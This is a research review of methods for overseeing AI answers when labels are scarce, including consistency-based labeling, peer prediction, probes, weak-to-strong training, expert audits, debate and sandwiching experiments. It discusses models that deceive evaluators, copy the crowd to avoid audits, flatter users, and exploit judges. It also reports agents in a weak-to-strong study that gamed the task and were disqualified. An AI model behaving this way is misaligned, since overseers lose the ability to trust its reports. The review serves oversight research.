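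Suppose three models sincerely answer Philadelphia and a fourth answers Harrisburg. Using the scores in the table, each of the three averages −0.10 and the fourth averages −0.69. Training on these scores would teach the models to say Philadelphia. This is a realistic concern because accurate models often choose the same wrong answer.

Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that had learned from ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people, without being told to. Weak experts could identify its answers too. This is better evidence about real deception, but a habit one model picked up in training is still different from a false belief the whole group holds.

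### Labels that predict one another

A single model can also check its answers against each other. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together and then trains the model on them. It starts from a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. The search tries to maximize

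α × [sum, over every example, of log P(its label | all the other labeled examples)] − (number of contradictions)

The first part is high if the model can guess each label from the rest. The second part penalizes labels that can't all be true, such as "correct" for two different answers to the same sum. α sets the balance between the two parts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements. The first two are "lying is more harmless than honesty" and its reverse, and the other two make the same comparison between hacking a program's tests and writing correct code. Exactly one statement in each pair can be true, so there are four ways to label them without contradiction. Two of these treat honesty as harmless but correct code as harmful, or vice versa, so the labels in one pair don't help predict those in the other. The other two apply the same idea of harmlessness to both pairs,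 and the model favors the one that fits the meaning of "harmless" it has learned.

With thousands of examples there are too many sets of labels to compare, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this contradicts an earlier label, try the consistent alternatives and keep the best one.
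4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The third step is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is small. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, and the formula counts a contradictory pair twice. One contradiction therefore lowers the score by 2 points, as much as a drop in the model's confidence in a single label from 90% to 86%.

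The table shows how accurate Llama models were after training on different labels, or after seeing them as examples in a prompt.

| Task | Trusted labels | Crowd labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
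| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On Alpaca, ICM's labels beat labels from human annotators, but the answer key for that test was a majority vote of four people. So ICM's labels were better for predicting majority opinion than training labels that each came from one person. The result can't show that the model was right where the majority was wrong.

The blog posts are better evidence of that, because the bloggers had reported their own gender. Human annotators labeled about 60% of the pairs correctly, while the model labeled about 80% correctly, even though it was trained without the correct labels.

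Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The method labeled 5,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's responses during training. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

### How much of this ICM explains

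Much simpler methods come close to ICM on the same tests. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that on Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it several with correct labels. Apparently the model could already judge the replies, and the example only had to show the format. On Alpaca and GSM8K, training a model on its own first guesses, with contradictions removed, nearly matched training on trusted labels.

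They also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on 256 Alpaca examples, label accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but identifying the peak requires an answer key.

Another reason the TruthfulQA result may be too high is that the consistency check uses information about which answers to a question share the same true label. Answers that contradict each other but share a label must all be false, so this information reveals part of the answer key.

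Trusted labels also help more when there are more of them. With more than ten times as many training examples, they improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while the simple methods improved it less or not at all. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM with that many examples.

### The truth and what people believe

ICM finds a concept that the model already uses to tell examples apart. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this rule, and ICM did no better than chance. ICM can also find the wrong concept if it fits the examples better than truth does.

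A search for labels that are consistent and predict one another well can settle on popular opinion instead of the truth. Suppose a model has to label 100 statements, and most people are right about 80 of them. Labeling every statement truthfully produces no contradictions, and neither does following popular opinion. If the model can predict each true label from the others with 85% confidence, the logarithms of those probabilities add up to −16. If it can predict each popular label with 90% confidence, perhaps because people's opinions fill the text it learned from, they add up to −11. The search selects the higher total, so it will choose popular opinion and get 20 labels wrong.

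Training on human labels has the same weakness. A model that outputs what it internally represents as true and a model that outputs what people would believe earn the same reward on questions that people judge correctly, but the second model earns more on questions that people get wrong. Researchers call the second model a human simulator. The term comes from 2021 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge, the attempt to find out what a model internally represents as true even when its answers are false.

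Peer prediction can still favor a popular answer over the true one. Qiu and colleagues' proofs assume that each model has one private answer, but a real model may have learned both the true answer and the popular one. If all the models learned popular opinion from much the same text, the popular answer may predict the other models' answers better than the true one does.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) tested whether a model that gives false answers still represents the true ones. Mallen and Belrose trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. Bob's answers to addition problems, for example, had a first digit that was one too high.

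Mallen and Belrose then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They trained the probes only on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. They measured how often a true statement scored higher than a false one, where guessing gives 50%. The best kind of probe averaged 72%, compared with 59% for the models' own answers as Bob and 80% for their answers as Alice.

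So the models still represented much of the truth while giving Bob's answers. The model's answer was correct for every question the probes saw in training, so they could have learned to predict what the model was about to say. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the false answer.

Two kinds of probe trained without labels did worse. They scored 66% when trained on Alice's easy questions and 61% and 63% when trained on everything, which is how a method without labels would normally be trained. Bob's mistakes were also a recent and minor addition to each model. Popular misconceptions appear throughout models' training text, so they may be harder to separate from the truth. Mallen and Belrose point out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than other methods, provided that its errors are unrelated to theirs.

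### Tests designed to be difficult

Standard benchmarks may make these methods look better than they are. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets with three problems likely in real use: a feature that is more salient than truth, very unequal numbers of right and wrong examples, and questions with no clear answer.

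They compared several methods, including:

- Repeated prompting, in which a model labels some examples and then uses those labels as a guide for labeling more. It stands in for ICM, which the researchers did not run.
- Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that gives confident and opposite scores to "yes" and "no" answers to the same question.
- Principal component probes, which use the directions in which the internal activity for "yes" and "no" differs most. An ensemble combines many of them.
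- An easy-to-hard probe, which learns from simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, where the answers are known.

One of the first tests comes close to the human simulator problem. A model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a math problem after reading that a professor had given one of the two answers, which the researchers picked at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2.

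Other tests used features that occur naturally. With a prompt about whether a political statement was accurate, most methods sorted the statements into left-wing and right-wing instead. With a prompt about whether an online comment was sexually explicit, most methods labeled toxic comments at least about as readily as sexually explicit ones.

For the second problem, models trained on sequences of computer commands that were all or nearly all safe, then had to tell safe sequences from malicious ones. For the third, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions and checked whether the methods assigned lower confidence to the opinions.

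| Method | Picked up the wrong feature | Ranked safe commands above malicious ones | On political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompting | Politics, but not toxicity | At most 75% of the time | Overconfident |
| Contrast-consistent search | Politics and toxicity | At most 75% | Separated math from politics |
| Ensembles of principal component probes | Toxicity, but not politics | At most 75% | Overconfident |
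| Easy-to-hard probe | Politics and toxicity | 87% with a large model, 67% with a small one | Overconfident |

No method did well on all three problems. The easy-to-hard probe did best on the commands because it never used the lopsided training data, but it needed the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Combining methods sometimes helped, as with the ensembles on political statements. The companion post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* adds that repeated prompting marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Those labels are consistent and easy to predict from one another, but they don't answer a factual question.

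On math problems, contrast-consistent search worked as well as usual, or better, when every solution in the training data was wrong, but it did much worse when every solution was right.

Some methods also had help in the tests that they would not have in real use. Training a probe without labels doesn't establish which end of its scale means "true", so Canavan and colleagues used the answer key to choose the better direction. They also used a standard math test to pick which layer of the model to read. On the other hand, both Llama models are far behind the best models of 2026, and a stronger model might distinguish truth from other features more clearly. ICM might also do better than its substitute, although the two produced labels of similar accuracy on easier tests.

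Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about failures that nobody notices. They had both sets of labels, so they could see that a method had sorted statements by politics. Someone using the method on questions that people can't answer would see only a consistent set of labels.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training does use labels, but they come from a supervisor that is less capable than the model it trains. In experiments, a small model plays the part of the human supervisor. Researchers train the small model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a larger model, the student, on those labels. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

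(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of the larger model trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to teach a model with 14 billion parameters. On science questions, GPT-2 was right 64.7% of the time. The larger model reached 77.9% when trained on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% when trained on correct labels. Its lead over GPT-2 was therefore 13.2 points with GPT-2's labels, or 46% of the 28.7-point lead it had with correct ones.

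The student can outperform its teacher because it already contains a lot of information about the subject, and the teacher's labels mainly specify the task. This works best if the teacher's errors look random. If the teacher always labels the largest city as the capital, its errors follow a simple rule, which the student may learn.

Lang and colleagues therefore train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. When its confidence is high, they use its own answer as the label instead of the teacher's. This recovered 65% of the gap on science questions, but only 15% on BoolQ, where three of the other methods they tested made the student less accurate than its teacher. Their method also needs a separate set of questions with known answers to train this prediction. *Trust Functions* (2026) takes a related approach, using the model's internal activity to decide which of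 the teacher's labels to trust.

The largest recent gains came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) spent seven days tuning earlier methods on pairs of chatbot responses and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding.

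One of the agents' other methods resembles Dawid and Skene's loop, but it also uses the student's own predictions and retrains the student in each round. It recovered 78% of the gap on the chatbot responses. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

Some of the agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In coding, another ran the programs to see whether they worked. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

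The agents never saw the correct labels for the training or test questions, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered. The answer key therefore helped them choose between methods, even though the student never trained on it. People supervising a model on questions they can't answer wouldn't have that score.

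## Using these methods in scalable oversight

The overseer of an AI system can use patterns of agreement to choose which answers to check, to estimate how often the model is right when it disagrees with people, or to reward the model during training. These uses are in order of how much harm a mistake does. Choosing the wrong answers wastes some checks, a bad estimate misleads whoever relies on it, and a bad reward changes the model itself.

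| Use | Methods that suit it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to check | Disagreement between people or models, surprising votes, low confidence | Nobody checks the errors that everyone shares |
| Estimating how often the model is right | Expert verdicts on a random sample, with agreement patterns as a cross-check | The experts make mistakes too |
| Rewarding the model | Checked answers, proofs, real outcomes | Training teaches the model to exploit flaws in the scoring |

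### Choosing what to check

A weak signal is good enough for this job, because an expert still makes the final decision. He and colleagues chose which remarks to send to experts by the entropy of their six language models' votes:

disagreement = −(sum, over every label, of p log₂ p) / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models and p is the share of them that chose a given label. The score is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. With six models, a five-to-one split scores 0.25 and an even split between two labels scores 0.39.

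Vote predictions could help in the same way. Suppose a model and a crowd disagree on 1,200 yes/no items, and the model is right on 780 of them. The overseer checks only the disputes in which the surprisingly popular answer supports the crowd. If the rule picks the right side 80% of the time, the overseer will find 336 of the model's 420 errors in 492 checks. With the much weaker rates from the 2017 football season, the overseer would find 77% of the errors in about 740 checks, compared with 62% if the same number of checks were random.

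At the football rates, the rule is useful for choosing items but not for judging them. It would pick the right side in only 57% of the disputes, while always siding with the model would be right in 65%. Liu's results with code reviews also suggest using these methods to choose items rather than judge them, because the truth serum scores were slightly less accurate than a majority vote but better calibrated.

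### An audit with 200 expert checks

Suppose a model answers 10,000 yes/no items and differs from the crowd on 12% of them. Experts check 100 of the 1,200 disputes, chosen at random, and side with the model in 65. The 95% confidence interval for the model's share of disputes is about 55% to 74%. By the disagreement identity, the model is more accurate than the crowd by

0.12 × (2 × 0.65 − 1) = 0.036

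or 3.6 percentage points, with a range of roughly 1 to 6.

This doesn't show how accurate the model is, so the experts also check 100 of the 8,800 items on which the model and the crowd agree. If they find five errors, that implies about 440 shared errors, more than the 420 the model makes in the disputes. The model's accuracy is then about 91.4% and the crowd's 87.8%. An overseer who checked only disputes would miss about half of the model's mistakes.

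The second estimate is much less certain. Five errors in 100 checks are compatible with a true error rate from 2% to 11%, so the model's accuracy could be between 86% and 94% even if the figure for the disputes were exact. The overseer should use about 154 of 200 checks on agreements and 46 on disputes to estimate the accuracy as precisely as possible. All 200 should go to disputes if the goal is instead to estimate the gap between the model and the crowd.

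Mistakes by the experts can shift both results. Let v be the chance that they side with the model when it is right, and u the chance that they side with it when it is wrong. The model's true share of disputes is then

(measured share − u) / (v − u)

If the experts are right 90% of the time whichever side is correct, v is 0.9 and u is 0.1. The true share is then 69%, and the gap is 4.5 points instead of 3.6. But if the experts always side with the model when it is right and also do so 30% of the time when it is wrong, the true share is 50% and the gap disappears. The overseer can estimate v and u by mixing in disputes with known answers, if those are about as hard as the rest.

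Small mistakes by experts matter more when they check cases where the model and the crowd agree. Experts who wrongly reject 5% of correct answers would report about five errors in 100 answers even if there were none, so a second expert should recheck every reported error.

### When the model knows more than its raters

If the model is more capable than every rater, v and u move closer together. Suppose the model is right in 95% of its disputes, but the experts identify the right side only 60% of the time. They will then side with the model in 59% of disputes. The model is 10.8 points ahead of the crowd, but the lead estimated from the audit will be only 2.2 points. If the experts can only guess, v equals u and the audit contains no information about who is right.

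The surprisingly popular rule fails for the same reason, and estimates based on agreement still count a shared misconception as evidence of accuracy.

Experts who can't name the right answer may still rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist might not know what illness a patient has but be sure that it isn't heart failure. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgments to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that is right 70% of the time will choose the excluded option on 10% of questions. Multiplying by three gives its 30% error rate. The method overestimates accuracy if experts mostly exclude absurd options that the model would never choose.

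### When the model can predict its raters

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that under uncertainty, language models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying the truth. They didn't test whether models can predict human raters' answers, but a model trained on human text and ratings may be good at that too.

Suppose the model in the audit learns to predict the crowd's answers and gives them whenever its own would have differed. Its accuracy falls from 91.4% to 87.8%, and the number of errors it shares with the crowd rises from 440 to 1,220. The disputes disappear, which could look like progress, and an overseer who checks disputes has nothing left to check. Random checks of the agreements would find errors in about 12% of items instead of 5%, although it would take a few hundred checks to be confident of the change.

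A model could follow the crowd only on items that experts seem unlikely to check. The overseer should therefore choose the items for experts to check at random, after the model has answered. Raters should vote and predict how others will vote before they see the model's answer, so that it can't influence either.

Having the model predict the crowd's vote might cost less than asking people for predictions, but it would remove the signal the surprisingly popular rule depends on. In the Philadelphia example, people predict that 81% will vote yes, but only 67% do. The gap exists because many of them wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital and predict the vote they would expect if it were. A model that correctly predicted 67% would leave no gap, so neither answer would be surprisingly popular.

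### When training rewards agreement

If models are rewarded for agreeing with the crowd in the audit, one that is always right earns 87.8% of the available reward and one that copies the crowd earns all of it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes judging an oversight method by how much it favors truth-telling over deception. By that standard, rewarding agreement is counterproductive here, since it favors copying the crowd over being right by about 12 percentage points.

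Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, usually rewards answers that people prefer. This can produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear. *The State of HUMAINE*, from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, describes more than 100,000 comparisons between anonymous chatbots. Raters rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but training on the pooled ratings still produced sycophancy. Presumably, training can encourage flattery even when raters reward it only a little.

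Bayesian truth serum can reduce sycophancy, at least in a model that already knows the answer. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a model answer the same true/false question many times after reading the user's opinion. Each response included a prediction of how the others would answer, and its truth serum score became its training reward. Suppose 60% of the responses agree with the user, but the prediction in every response was 75%. Agreeing then scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 on the first part of the score, and disagreeing scores log(0.40/0.25) = +0.47.

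After training, the share of answers that the model changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on correct answers did about as well. The effect disappeared when the researchers left the prediction score out of the reward. But a simpler rule that uses no predictions and gives rarer answers a higher reward also worked, while two other versions of the truth serum did not. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy falls because of the extra reward for rare answers, not because honesty is guaranteed to be an equilibrium.

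If they are right, the method depends on the rarer answer being the honest one. All the responses also come from the same model, so a false belief it holds without any pressure will appear in most of them. The score rewards the model for reporting what it believes, even if the belief is wrong.

### Looking for new evidence

The methods so far reweigh opinions that people or models already have. An overseer can instead look for evidence that might change those opinions.

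| Method | New evidence | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Arguments for both answers | Which argument is better |
| Breaking a claim into parts | A verdict on each part | Whether the parts support the whole |
| Retrieval | Documents from outside the model | Whether they are reliable and relevant |
| Formal proof | Steps that a computer can check | Whether the formal statement matches the question |

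In a debate, two models defend opposite answers, and a less capable judge chooses between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a pair of statements, one true and one false, in three short turns each. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

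Judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterward. In a comparison group, judges questioned a single model that argued for the false statement half the time. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges in that group and 80 in the other. With so few people, the debate group's final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could be chance.

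Both groups would also have done much better by asking GPT-5.2, which chose the true statement about 85% of the time without any debate. Debate could still be useful, because it is meant for cases where nobody knows whether to trust the model.

Combining the judges' answers helped. A vote weighted by confidence was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterward. Having the judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. In Koriat's experiments, though, confidence followed the consensus even when the consensus was wrong. The debate may have helped here by giving the judges a new basis for their confidence.

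Debate helped language-model judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. When copies of the same model discussed a debate in panels of three, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer (26%) than a wrong one (18%). In panels of different models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one.

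Carro and colleagues also review recent attempts to train models through debate. In one, debating before a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

Breaking a claim into parts makes each judgment easier but produces more false alarms overall. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, about 40% of sound ten-step arguments will receive at least one objection. A flaw can also lie in how the steps fit together. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared two research proposals that differed by a single planted flaw, and missed many of the flaws. They tended to reward specific detail and conventional methods even when these contained the flaw. Real proposals are harder to check because they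 don't come with a sound copy for comparison.

Retrieval gives people evidence from outside the model, but they may use it badly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, showed 106 British freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers knew most of the answers were right (75% were). After researching each question online for about 20 minutes, they were right 74% of the time. A list of research questions written by GPT-4 didn't help, and the group that received it scored 73%. For the problems GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

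After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Some explained they had found nothing to contradict the model. Finding nothing is weak evidence that an answer is right. If research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, a search that finds nothing should raise confidence from 75% to 81%. But a search that exposes an error should lower confidence by much more, so average confidence in the wrong answers should have fallen. The increase suggests people were looking for confirmation or misreading what they found.

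Formal proof relies least on human judgment, but few of the questions an overseer asks can be stated formally. The model also has to produce a correct answer for the proof checker to accept. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when the most common answer to a problem from the MATH benchmark was wrong, 65% to 87% of a model's wrong responses gave that same answer. Generating more attempts is an inefficient way to find a proof if most of them repeat the same mistake.

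### Sandwiching experiments

Researchers can test an oversight method before they need it on questions that experts can already answer. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts use the method to supervise a model, and experts then mark the result. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of the two groups. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between the model's performance under non-expert supervision and its performance under expert supervision.

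In an influential experiment of this kind, published in 2022, a team led by Samuel Bowman found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that longer conversations went with lower accuracy on general-knowledge questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking to the model made people less accurate.

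Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. That strategy can look like successful oversight. If someone knows 40% of the answers and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 75% of which are right, they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85%. They outscore the model because they already know some answers it gets wrong, without catching any mistakes by examining its reasoning. This advantage disappears once the model gets all of those answers right.

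Recchia and colleagues describe a smaller experiment in a longer version of the paper. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with a model that was right on three of them. They scored 71%, lower than the model's 75%. They gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, but their score implies that they also rejected about 100 of its right answers. Reading arguments for both sides beforehand made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Any test of an oversight method should therefore include a group that always accepts the model's answers.

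No published study seems to have asked human overseers of an AI system for vote predictions, or paid them using Bayesian truth serum. Qiu et al. and Mytsyk et al. used language models as the respondents. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* proposes a better way to pay the people whose feedback trains AI systems. It notes that giving honest answers a higher average score may not be enough to encourage honesty if payment isn't proportional to the score, as when only the top scorers receive a bonus. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also studies how to assess and pay these people, who may give poor ratings because they are tired or lack expertise.

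Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) released the closest available data in *SP-Rank*, which contains 12,384 responses from 1,152 people, most of them with both a vote and a prediction. They suggest using the data to train reward models. But participants ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price, and did not judge an AI system's work.

A sandwiching experiment could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Non-experts would answer each question and predict how the group would vote before seeing the model's answer, and the experts' answer key would stay hidden until the end. Researchers could then test the surprisingly popular rule, agreement-based estimates and debate on the same disputes, against a baseline of always trusting the model. If the model and the crowd disagreed on 12% of questions, about 1,700 questions would produce 200 disputes. If a method overruled the model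 in about 40% of those disputes, an increase in accuracy on the disputes from 65% to 75% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.
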